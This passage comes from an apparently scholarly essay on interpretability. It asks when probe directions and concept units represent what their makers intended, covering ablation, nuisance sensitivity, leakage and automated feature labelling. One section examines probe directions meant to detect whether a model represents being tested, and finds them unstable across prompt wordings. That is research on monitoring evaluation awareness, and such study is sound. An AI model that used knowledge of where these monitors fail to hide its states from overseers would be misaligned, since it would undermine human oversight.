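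*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* found something closer to case C in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. For four concepts, the researchers traced which features contributed to a probe's output and which contributed to the model's next word. Deleting the features that contributed only to the probe never changed the most likely next word, while deleting those that contributed only to the next word always changed it and barely changed the probe's score. This contrast is partly to be expected, because the researchers chose the second set for its contribution to the next word, and it was usually the larger set. The most likely word is also a coarse measure, because its probability could fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without another word overtaking it.

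A statistically significant probe result is weak evidence that a model uses the information. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studied directions that predict when a model will give in and change its answer. Probes in three models scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Deleting the direction had no effect in the first two models, even though the first model's probe had done significantly better than chance. In the third, deleting it reduced the share of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. The paper suggests that a probe's score may need to be well above the level of statistical significance before the direction affects the model's behavior, but it gives no threshold because three models are too few to establish one.

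A probe may detect a concept almost perfectly using a direction that has almost no effect on the model's behaviour. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) examined how authority affects a model's choice between information in its prompt and facts it learned in training. A direction for authority found using questions about states also detected authority in questions about countries, and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.995 to 1.000. But across all 28 layers, intervening with the transferred direction had an effect of at most 0.014 in one case and 0.038 in the other. In ordinary prompts, authority changed the model's behaviour by 0.454 for countries and 0.492 for states. A direction fitted to the same kind of question it is tested on might still have a larger effect than the transferred ones.

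One reason for such results is that the best direction for reading a concept may differ from the best one for changing the model's behaviour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between conflicting instructions, such as using JSON and using plain text. The most successful direction, an average over several conflicts, worked at a peak rate of 0.530. A direction that should have separated the cases better reached only 0.156 and also led to refusals and repetition.

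A probe can use any reliable difference between angry and calm messages, however small, even if it has no effect on later layers. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "causally inert" if moving along it barely changes the output, and "dead weight" if a probe still relies heavily on it. According to the paper's subtitle, probes trained without regularisation (usually a penalty on large weights) favour such features.

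*Pretty Linear Liars* also sets a stricter standard than having some effect on the output. Let f be the value that a direction supposedly represents and g(f) the output that this value should produce. If an intervention raises f by δf, the output should become g(f + δf). Suppose a model refunds £2 for each point of anger on a ten-point scale. Raising the anger score from 3 to 5 should raise the refund from £6 to £10. If the refund jumps to £40, or the reply becomes gibberish, the intervention has had an effect, but we have no reason to say that the direction represents the anger score. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction for whether an answer is correct. In these small tests, adding the directions changed the outputs, but not in the intended way.

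### Use in some contexts, and to some degree

A model may use the same component for some inputs and not for others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a component that is strongly active on most forms of the verb "to be" and similar verbs. Its activity typically affects the output when the verb follows a word like "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is". After a personal pronoun, the component is usually just as active but has little effect. An experimenter who tested only sentences with personal pronouns would probably conclude that the model doesn't use it.

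Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, analyse a direction's influence as the product of three factors. Capacity is how sensitive the output is to movement along the direction. Responsiveness is how easily the concept can be promoted in the current context. Alignment is how well the direction matches the way the model encodes the concept in that context. Because the factors multiply, a direction has no influence in a context where any of them is zero, even if it would have influence in another.

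Shafran and Geva also trained probes that could use only the directions that affect the output. These probes were 17% to 118% better for steering than ordinary ones, depending on the model, and only 3% worse at detecting the concept. So even when an ordinary probe's direction is inactive, the model may still use the concept, because another direction may carry almost the same information and affect the output much more.

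Use is also a matter of degree. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that every active feature has some effect on the features in later layers, and that the great majority of these effects are weak and unimportant. If any effect counted as use, requiring that a model use a direction would exclude almost nothing. Researchers have to decide how large an effect must be to count, and Harding accepts that the threshold depends on what they want to explain. In case C we can stipulate that the effect is exactly zero, but researchers could disagree about whether a model uses a real direction with an effect of 0.014.

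### When ablation misses use

An ablation may also change nothing even though the model uses the information, because the model may have a second copy of it. Suppose two directions register anger, each with a score of 1 for an angry message, and the model apologises if either score is above 0.5. Deleting either direction alone changes nothing because the other still triggers the apology. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that the model used neither, although deleting both would end the apologies.

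The copies can also work in different ways. If both contribute to every apology, the model seems to use both, just as two people leaning on a door both help keep it shut even if either could manage alone. But a later component might read the second copy only when the first is missing. In that case the second copy has no role in ordinary replies, and it has an effect in the experiment only because the first copy was removed.

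*Refit the Probe* (2026) states in its subtitle that "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". Its title suggests training a new probe after the ablation to see whether it can still find the concept. The number of directions a researcher has to remove varies by task. Removing one direction caused the full loss of accuracy when models had to track whether a count was odd or even, but for nested brackets, some early layers required removing several.

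Deleting more features can change fewer of a model's answers, because features can cancel each other out. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, deleting the top 96 features that the probe shared with the model changed 31% of the answers, but deleting all 126 changed only 10%, because the last 30 had been pushing the answers in the opposite direction. Anyone who tested only the full set would have underestimated how much the model relied on the features in it.

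Harding suggests looking at the intervention's immediate effect as well as the final output. If deleting a direction changes what the next layer would predict, but a later layer compensates, then the next layer was using the information. Researchers can also add to a direction instead of deleting it, since a backup that compensates for missing anger may not compensate for extra anger. But adding to a direction can activate pathways that are normally dormant, which makes that test unreliable too, so evidence from several kinds of intervention is more convincing than any single result. Showing that a direction belongs in case C would require finding that no reasonable intervention has an effect across a wide range of inputs, and such evidence is rare.

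### Why representation might require use

The main argument for requiring use is that people attribute representations to explain behaviour. If we say that a model apologised because it represented the customer as angry, we imply that it might not have apologised otherwise. In case C that implication would be false. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes such readable states as possibly "epiphenomenal", meaning present in the model but without causal influence on its outputs.

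If information counted as a representation even when nothing used it, almost everything would represent almost everything else. *Representation in large language models* points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the type of ink at the factory that printed it, as well as about the city's streets. Someone who finds their way with the map uses only the information about the streets, so the paper says that the map represents only the streets to them. A model's activations raise the same problem on a larger scale, because they preserve nearly all the information in the input. A powerful enough probe could probably detect from them whether a message has an even number of vowels, but few people would say that the model represents that.

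Defenders of idle representations could reply that this proves too much, since anger in case C is easy to read. A simple linear probe can find it, while the number of vowels would require a complicated one. Earlier layers must have collected the scattered signs of anger into a single direction. Anger and the vowels do differ in this way, but the difference concerns how the information got there, and a by-product can be easy to read too, just as the noise of a heart is easy to hear.

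### Why an idle state might still represent

People have many beliefs that they aren't currently using. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes active attitudes from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive but can become active. For example, he believes that Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. He suggests that in a neural network, dispositional attitudes would be in the weights and active ones in the activations.

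This is a good reason not to require constant use, but it gives less support for counting the anger direction in case C as a representation. The sleeping philosopher would use his belief if somebody woke him and asked about France, whereas no customer's message leads the model to use its anger direction. The example fits the component for "to be" much better, because the model uses that component in some sentences but not in others.

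Chalmers also shows that we can't tell from information alone what a system represents or what its goals are. A thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. To tell which is which, we have to know how the device responds to the difference between them. Similarly, we can know that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model without knowing whether it represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", or whether it treats either as a goal.

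A stronger defence of case C is that the model might use the direction for another task. Suppose the company also has the model write weekly summaries of complaints, and these mention how angry the customers were. If the summaries depend on the direction, then the direction meets Harding's use criterion for writing summaries, even though it fails for answering messages. The claim that the model never uses some information covers every task it could perform, so an experiment on one task can't establish it.

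Training may also lead the model to use information that it previously ignored. For example, engineers might fine-tune the model to pass angry customers to human staff, and the later layers might then begin to use the direction from case C. The direction itself needn't change. A defender of idle representations can say that even before the fine-tuning, the direction explained why the model would need so little training to learn the new job. An opponent can accept this explanation but say that it requires only information, not representation. A seam of coal similarly explains why a mine later succeeded, even though the coal had no purpose before it was mined.

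Some evidence suggests that information becomes readable before models use it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) makes this claim in its subtitle. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed the Pythia family of language models through training and compared a probe that could read the whole activation with one restricted to directions that affect the output. During training, the unrestricted probe came to outperform the restricted one at all five usable model sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, as we would expect if models accumulated information faster than they used it. However, the paper cautions that the restricted probe may simply have become less effective. In the two smallest models, neither the claim nor its opposite has much support, because the probe couldn't reliably find the information.

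People outside the model can also use information that the model ignores. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in its activations. Researchers could work out the subject by comparing these activations with the original model's. Being useful to an investigator, whether or not the model uses them, doesn't make these traces the model's representations of the subject, just as tree rings aren't a tree's representations of its age merely because people can count them.

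Harding's framework can handle outside readers if we count them as part of the system. Suppose the company connects a probe to the direction in case C, and a supervisor telephones any customer whose score is high. If we treat the model, the probe and the supervisor as one system, the direction passes the use test, because deleting it would stop the calls. It can also misrepresent, since a high score for the birthday message would lead to an unnecessary call. The direction then represents anger for the company's system, though it still represents nothing for the model on its own. It would stop representing anger for the company's system if the supervisor disconnected the probe and nobody else read the direction.

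## Do probes and built-in concept units track what their makers intended?

An engineer who trains an anger probe, or builds an anger unit into a network, decides beforehand what it should track, so we can compare the result with what the engineer intended. Researchers have done this for several kinds of probe and built-in unit. Many of these probes and units also track something else, even when they are very accurate.

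### From an intention to a set of examples

The training data for an anger probe are messages that the engineer has marked 1 or 0, with no definition of anger. So the engineer's intention can affect the probe only through the choice of messages, the marks and the fitting method.

The training examples may fit several concepts equally well. Suppose every angry message in the data is in capitals and every calm one is in lower case. Four rules then fit the data perfectly: "angry", "in capitals", "angry and in capitals" and "angry or in capitals". They differ only on angry messages in lower case and calm messages in capitals, which the data don't include. Adding one message of each missing kind would separate the rules, while adding ten thousand of the existing kinds would not. An angry message in lower case, labelled 1, rules out the second and third rules, and "HAPPY BIRTHDAY TO YOUR TEAM",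 labelled 0, rules out the fourth.

Real data are harder to repair because messages also differ in length, politeness, topic and other ways, and because a probe can be accurate without fitting every example. If 90% of the angry messages and 10% of the calm ones are in capitals, a probe that responds only to capitals is right 90% of the time.

Cappelen and Dever use the programmer's intention to choose between rules like these, as when Pat mismarks three old loans. That intention may determine what a score ought to mean, but the probe's weights come from the examples. If the examples fit more than one rule, the weights may implement one that the engineer never considered.

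### Two scores with the same accuracy

Klein's two scores, T and T + 0.5N, show why we can't learn this from a probe's accuracy. As before, T is 1 for an angry message and N is 1 for a message in capitals.

| Message | T | N | First score: T | Second score: T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, in capitals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Angry, lower case | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Calm, in capitals | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
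| Calm, lower case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A cut-off of 0.75 sorts all four kinds of message correctly with either score. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen angry message scores higher than a randomly chosen calm one, is 1 for both. But retyping a calm message in capitals changes only the second score, from 0 to 0.5.

Klein turns this into a measure of nuisance sensitivity:

sensitivity = (average change in score when only N changes) ÷ (average score when T = 1 − average score when T = 0).

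If half the messages of each kind are in capitals, the second score averages 1.25 for angry messages and 0.25 for calm ones. The gap is 1, so the sensitivity is 0.5: retyping a calm message in capitals raises its score by half the gap between the averages. If the score used 0.9N instead of 0.5N, the sensitivity would be 0.9 and the AUROC would still be 1.

### Klein's experiment

To find out how much real probes differ in this way, Klein trained many of them on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each of the four settings had an intended concept and one nuisance attribute, and Klein chose training texts in which the two agreed 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. At 90%, for example, nine in ten reviews that praised a restaurant's service also praised its food.

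In each setting, Klein fitted 70 standard probes, using three methods at seven layers. The simplest method took the difference between the two classes' average activations. The others were logistic regression and partial least squares, which builds a score from a few directions that vary with the labels. Klein fitted another 35 probes after removing directions associated with the nuisance.

The test was to edit a text so that only the nuisance changed. Klein used existing human-written edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model made the rest. In biographies, it swapped pronouns, first names and gendered nouns. In product reviews, it either removed a negation, such as by changing "doesn't work" to "fails", or added a first-person reference, such as by changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend". Two language models, including the one that had made these edits, then judged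 each pair of texts. Klein kept only the edits that both accepted, which was 93% for the biographies but 41% for the restaurant reviews. As a check, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which barely changed the scores.

For probes trained on texts with 90% agreement, the table gives the range of sensitivity among those statistically equivalent in accuracy to the best one.

| Texts | Intended concept | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
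|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

For Qwen, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score between 54% and 83% of the way to the opposite class. When an edit reversed the opinion of the service, the score of every restaurant probe with near-best accuracy moved by roughly the full gap between the classes, so checking only that the probes responded to service wouldn't have exposed the problem.

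Picking the most accurate probe doesn't reliably reduce nuisance sensitivity either. Among the better probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting and model.

In an additional test, Klein trained toxicity probes on online comments in which toxicity usually went with a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The most accurate probes tended to score harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither. Judged by the usual accuracy figure, which was as high as 0.94, the probes would have seemed to detect toxicity as intended.

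The largest effect, from the restaurant edits, rests on the least evidence. Only 86 of these edits passed the judges, and only nine Qwen probes and eight Gemma probes met the strict test of equal accuracy. However, five people had labelled each of these reviews, and by their labels 94% of the accepted edits in a larger check worked as intended. The negation edits are less trustworthy, because two further language models flagged between 12% and 22% of the accepted ones as changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or as breaking the text. Klein tested only linear probes and one nuisance at a time, so a probe that passed might still be sensitive to something untested.

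### How the nuisance gets into the score

In Klein's product reviews, a probe's reliance on a nuisance attribute depends more on the attribute's correlation with opinion in the probe's training data than on any natural connection between the two. Negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, so a probe might pick it up because it naturally goes with complaints. First-person references are about equally common in both (66% and 68%). Yet when Klein made each attribute agree with the opinion 90% of the time in the training data, the probes relied on first-person references at least as much as on negation.

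A small calculation shows why. Suppose the activation for a message is

h = Tu + Nv,

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. With 90% agreement, N averages 0.9 among angry messages and 0.1 among calm ones. The difference between the class averages is therefore u + 0.8v, and a probe that uses this direction computes T + 0.8N. With 50% agreement, N averages 0.5 in both classes, the v part cancels, and the probe computes T.

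Other methods can get a different mixture from the same examples. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that a direction along which two classes have very different averages still separates them badly if the activations also vary a lot along it within each class. A discriminant method takes that variation into account and gives such a direction less weight. So two engineers with the same intention and data, using different methods, can build probes that track different things.

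Training on texts with 50% agreement removed most of the effect. The most accurate probes then had sensitivities within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and product reviews, but for the restaurant reviews Qwen's were still between 0.02 and 0.28. For these reviews, u and v are far from perpendicular, and balancing the examples can't change that. If the cosine of the angle between them is c, a probe that uses u computes T + cN. Klein measured cosines of 0.65 to 0.83 between the service and food directions, although logistic regression avoided much of the resulting error.

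An average can also be near zero because errors cancel out. In the balanced restaurant data, food edits moved individual scores up or down by a median of 0.25, while the typical average was only 0.07.

Engineers can balance the data only for nuisances they know about. If they can name and label a nuisance, they can also choose a probe by how well it ranks the awkward cases, such as angry messages in lower case against calm ones in capitals. Choosing this way, with nuisance-removed probes among the candidates, cut the average sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.34 for Qwen on the restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.03 on the biographies. It lowered AUROC by less than 0.01.

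### Several known concepts at once

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) controlled the correlations between concepts more tightly by generating their own text. They used an artificial grammar to produce about 382,000 sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, so they could set how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, appeared together. For each concept, they found the probe or autoencoder feature whose score correlated best with the true labels, then averaged these correlations.

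Probes did equally well at correlations between the two concepts of up to about 0.5, and worse above that. This fits Klein's results fairly well. For balanced data, Klein's 70% agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.4, and 90% to 0.8. At 70% agreement, the sensitivity of the most accurate probes never exceeded 0.14 for the biographies and product reviews, but it reached 0.54 for the restaurant reviews. So a moderate correlation is often harmless, but not when the model's directions for the two concepts already overlap.

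Probes were better than sparse autoencoders at finding the known concepts when the correlation between the two concepts was 0.9 or lower, as one might expect, since the researchers had trained the probes to detect those concepts. The performance of one kind of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, held steady even when the two concepts always occurred together, though it started lower.

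Most of the autoencoder features responded to a single concept, but steering with them was much less selective. Mueller and colleagues divided the size of a feature's effect on its own concept by the combined size of its effects on the others. For a standard autoencoder on the small model Pythia-70M, the average was about 0.3, so the unintended changes together were usually larger than the intended one. A feature that tracks only sentiment can therefore be a poor way to change sentiment alone. The test sentences were simple and had only four labelled concepts, and the team doesn't claim to know how often this happens in ordinary text.

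### One concept and thirty-six directions

The wording of the examples can matter even when nobody would call it a nuisance. Several research groups have looked for a direction in a model's activations that shows whether the model represents that it is being tested. They take the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that look like ordinary use. A prompt can announce an evaluation in many ways, so each group has to choose a wording.

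Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The two prompts in each pair contained exactly the same task. Probe directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions would be close to perpendicular, so these directions share something, but the wording accounts for most of the direction.

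The choice also affected the conclusions. For four models in the Qwen2.5 family, Noël measured how well each direction separated 400 other texts and correlated the result with model size. Pairing one way of announcing the evaluation with each of three ways of suggesting ordinary use gave correlations of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation was positive for 21 and negative for 15. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher, and both results lie within this range.

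Four models are very few for a correlation. But Noël found largely the same relationship with size using separate halves of the texts, and both signs appeared again in two other model families.

Noël then estimated how reliable such a comparison between models is, using a formula from the theory of psychological measurement:

reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/kn).

Here k is the number of wordings and n is the number of sets of test items. The variance σ²_m measures real differences between models, σ²_mw and σ²_mi measure how much those differences depend on the wording and on the items, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. The reliability was 0.018 with one wording and one set of items, while the conventional target is 0.80. Adding items without limit would raise it only to 0.021, but adding wordings without limit would raise it to 0.541.

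A simpler problem with the 400 texts was that the "testing" ones were artificial multiple-choice questions, while the "ordinary use" ones were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction that Noël had stripped of any information about evaluation still got between 70% and 116% of the scores that one of the earlier studies had published.

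These results show that 36 directions made with the same intention can differ greatly. They don't show that models fail to represent being tested, and Noël doesn't say they do. A defender of the intention view could reply that a safety audit and a school exam are different things, so each wording expressed its own narrower intention. If so, the phrase "being evaluated" never picked out one concept for the direction to match, and the researchers who compared their models under that name weren't measuring the same thing.

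### Units with a concept assigned in advance

In a concept bottleneck model, the engineers assign each concept to a unit before training rather than searching for a direction. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which gave the design its name, writes the network as f(g(x)). For an X-ray x, g calculates values for concepts such as "bone spurs", and f predicts the severity of arthritis from those values alone. If the network misses a bone spur, a doctor can correct that unit's value, and f will recalculate the prediction.

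Engineers can train the two parts independently, giving f the correct concept values to learn from. They can train them in sequence, so that f learns from the values that g produces. Or they can train both together, by minimising

task loss + λ × concept loss,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Joint training changes the concept units whenever that improves the final prediction, whether or not it makes them better measures of their concepts.

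In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) built networks with a single concept unit to grade arthritis. For one concept, predicting the grade from the concept's correct value gave an error of 0.80. The jointly trained network, which also predicted the grade from that one concept alone, had an error of 0.44. It could hardly have done so much better unless its unit carried information about the grade that wasn't part of the concept. Joint training had the same effect for all ten concepts, whereas independent training gave errors close to those from the correct values.

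They also mapped which parts of a photograph affected the units in a network that identifies birds. A unit for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, and a unit for leg colour didn't depend on the legs. This evidence is weaker because they suspected the mapping methods were unsuited to such networks.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that concept units can carry extra information even when they are trained separately from the final task. They trained one unit for "is a 4" and another for "is a 5" on images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. They then froze the units and trained a second network to predict, from those two values alone, whether each digit was odd or even. Because the correct values are always "no", they give no information about this, and the accuracy should have been 50%, but it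 was 69%.

The units could help because they give probabilities, not plain answers. A digit that looks slightly like a 4 might get 0.03 where another gets 0.01, and such differences say something about the shape of the digit. Researchers call the extra information leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

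where y is the final answer, c the correct concept values and ĉ the values in the units. In the digit experiment, c leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about odd or even. An accuracy of 69% implies that ĉ removes at least 0.11 bits of it.

A person who sees a value near zero on the unit for "is a 4" correctly concludes that the digit isn't a 4. The second network uses the same value as a clue to whether the digit is odd. It uses almost nothing else, so on Shea's account, or Millikan's, the unit's name describes at most part of what the unit represents. If nothing used the clue, we could reasonably dismiss it as a by-product.

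### Attempts to keep other information out

Rounding the values to yes or no is only a partial remedy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that it brought accuracy back to about 50% on artificial tasks with uninformative concepts. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that enough rounded units can together still reveal a good deal about an image, even if their concepts are random. Neither adding spare units for the missing information nor forcing the units to be uncorrelated kept extra information out of the named units.

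Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, traced the problem to the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing its concept but does nothing to stop it from containing more. A unit that stored the entire image would satisfy this objective. They add a penalty that makes the unit's value predictable from the correct concept value alone. If two images show a red wing, the "red wing" unit should have the same value for both, apart from random noise.

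In one set of images, ordinary bottleneck networks removed 28% of the uncertainty about a task-relevant property outside the concept list. The strongest penalty reduced this to zero, but accuracy on the final task fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, because the listed concepts contained very little information about the answer and the network had been relying on other information. On bird photographs, the penalty had smaller effects, reducing the extra information from 3.8% to 2.4% and accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%. The units predicted their own concepts about as well as before, so a concept unit's accuracy does not show how much other information it contains.

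In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Espinosa Zarlenga argues that engineers shouldn't always try to prevent leakage, because their lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list omits "scales", for example, the network can't reliably recognise reptiles unless that information gets through some other way. On this view, leakage is harmless if the network stays accurate and its predictions improve when someone corrects its concept values. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the network to perform well when all its concept values are correct.

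Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replied that correcting a concept can still make the prediction worse. They proved that the damage has no upper limit, however close a network comes to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions. Roughly, the leaked information must include everything relevant that the concepts leave out, and information about each concept must stay in its own unit.

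Suppose, for example, that a network refunds customers £10 if its anger unit is 1, plus whatever a spare unit adds. The anger unit tends to miss polite but furious customers, so the spare unit learned during training to add £10 for them. These customers get the right refund even though the anger unit is wrong. If an engineer notices the mistake and changes the anger unit from 0 to 1, the customer gets £20 instead of £10.

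Training on fully corrected concepts may not prevent this in practice, because a network can have hundreds of concepts and people will correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. Combining the two kinds of training made harmful corrections much rarer and less severe, with little loss of accuracy.

This is progress, but towards a slightly different goal. Almudévar and colleagues want a unit that contains only its concept, while Espinosa Zarlenga and Verghese and colleagues want one that behaves properly when somebody corrects it. A unit might respond properly to correction and still contain other information. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) similarly concludes that leakage harms a network's use of its concepts more than its detection of them.

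A low leakage score can be misleading, too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, and one scored almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concept values.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same difficulty with questionnaires. A questionnaire meant to measure anxiety may also pick up depression, and since many people have both, its scores can match people's anxiety even when the questions are partly measuring depression. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it was meant to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote about it in 1955, and Klein applies it to probes.

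Some of the evidence should show that the score changes when the intended concept does. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued for also seeking discriminant evidence, which shows that the score doesn't depend on a related attribute when the intended concept is held fixed. Klein's restaurant probes did well on the first kind of evidence but often did badly on the second. Noël's results concern reliability, since a score that changes with every reasonable choice of wording can't be a good measure of one thing.

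This is a middle position between the intention and tracking views. The maker's intention determines what the score should measure, but whether it does so has to be judged from the evidence. In case B, the probe's 0.9 for the birthday message is still a mistake, but the engineer's intention doesn't make the probe a good measure of anger. Someone describing the probe honestly would say that it mostly detects capitals.

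What counts as a nuisance also depends on what the designer intended. Praise of the food is a distraction for a probe of opinions about the service, but it is part of the concept for a probe of the customer's overall opinion. Negation is a less clear case, because people use it to express bad opinions, and changing "not good" to "bad" may make the opinion stronger. Capitals are a similar case for an anger probe, because people use them to shout. If the engineer hasn't decided whether shouting is part of the concept or only a sign of it, no experiment can settle whether the probe should respond to it.

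Construct validity applies to an interpretation of a score, not to the score itself, so the probe in case B is a bad measure of anger but would be an excellent measure of capital letters. Validity also comes in degrees and can vary with the texts. An anger probe may work well on formal complaints, where nobody uses capitals, and badly on chat messages. Testing is never complete, because somebody can always think of another nuisance. Klein therefore treats passing these tests as necessary evidence but doesn't claim that it proves a probe valid.

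A critic could object that all this concerns when we are justified in trusting a score, not what the score represents. For a probe's output, it isn't obvious that these are separate questions. People built the probe to detect something, and once we know what that is and how well the probe detects it, we can explain both its mistakes and its usefulness. The objection is stronger for a concept unit, because the rest of the network may use the unit in a way its makers didn't plan. And we can't apply the approach to the direction in case E until somebody proposes an interpretation of it to test.

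## How well do labels describe features that nobody designed?

When a feature arises in training, its label is an interpretation that researchers have to test. A sparse autoencoder may have tens of thousands or even millions of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers usually use language models both to write the labels and to score them.

### How a feature gets its label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical labelling procedure. They ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they showed another language model 40 extracts on which it fired, each 32 tokens long with the activating words marked, and asked what the extracts had in common. In one example, the extracts include "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "forced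 to retreat", and the label begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

The last step is to score the label on other extracts. In simulation, a method Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will activate on each token. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

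Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests. In detection, the scoring model reads the label and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in an extract. In fuzzing, the researchers mark some tokens, and the scoring model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. When people rated 81 labels, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.59 with the detection scores.

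All three tests measure how well the label describes what the feature tracks. They don't test whether the model uses the feature.

### Precision and recall

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a yes-or-no prediction that the feature will fire on text that fits the label and not on other text. The label's precision is how often the feature fires on text that fits the label. Its recall is how often the text that activates the feature fits the label.

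Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 1,000 customer messages. A labelling model receives only the 20 messages that activate the feature most strongly, all of which threaten legal action, and labels it "threats of legal action". Of the 1,000 messages, 25 make such a threat, and the feature fires on 24 of them, so the label's precision is 96%. Its recall is only 24%, because most of the other 76 messages that activate the feature are milder complaints, and none threaten legal action. The label "complaints" might fit 120 messages, including 90 of the 100 that activate the feature. Its precision would be lower, at 75%, but its recall would be 90%.

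Paulo and colleagues found this pattern in real features. Labels based on the strongest examples were better for identifying text where a feature did not fire, but missed more of the text where it did, especially where it fired weakly. Labels based on examples from the whole range of firing strengths covered more of that text, but were sometimes too broad to be informative. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports average precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.64.

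The choice of test texts can hide low recall. Researchers have often tested labels on a mixture of random extracts and those that activate the feature most strongly. When *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used only random extracts, the scores fell significantly, though the autoencoder's features still scored higher than the alternatives in the study.

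A label's precision, the share of extracts fitting it that activate the feature, depends on how rare the feature is. Paulo and colleagues score each label on 100 extracts that activate the feature and 100 that don't, but they note that activating extracts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text. A label that fits 80 of the activating extracts and 5 of the others has a precision of 94% in the test. If 100 of a million ordinary extracts activated the feature, then at the same rates the label would fit 80 of those 100 and about 50,000 of the rest, so its precision would be below 0.2%.

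The label's precision and recall swap when the feature is used as a detector. For example, the share of angry messages on which an "anger" feature fires is the label's precision but the detector's recall.

### High scores without reading the label

A scorer can sometimes do well without using the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on the website Neuronpedia, covering 500 features of the small language model GPT-2. The extracts that activated a feature were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the strongest activation was on the middle token, the ninth.

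Chen therefore tried a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. The rule scored 0.979 in balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on activating extracts and its accuracy on silent ones. The language models that had read the labels scored 0.838.

This comparison needs some caution, partly because Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks and Chen had to reconstruct them from the program's code. If the program had placed the marks in silent extracts at random, the rule would have scored 0.880, which isn't a significant lead. Language models also rarely followed the position of the mark in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer, so the study doesn't show that they exploited the shortcut. But it does show that a score of 0.838 is weak evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label can score as much. Chen recommends always reporting the best such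 rule alongside the score.

Labels did help once Chen removed the shortcut by cutting extracts at random positions. One scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when given the correct labels, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. The labels therefore contained information about the 49 features in this test, but left much of their activity unexplained.

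### Feature absorption

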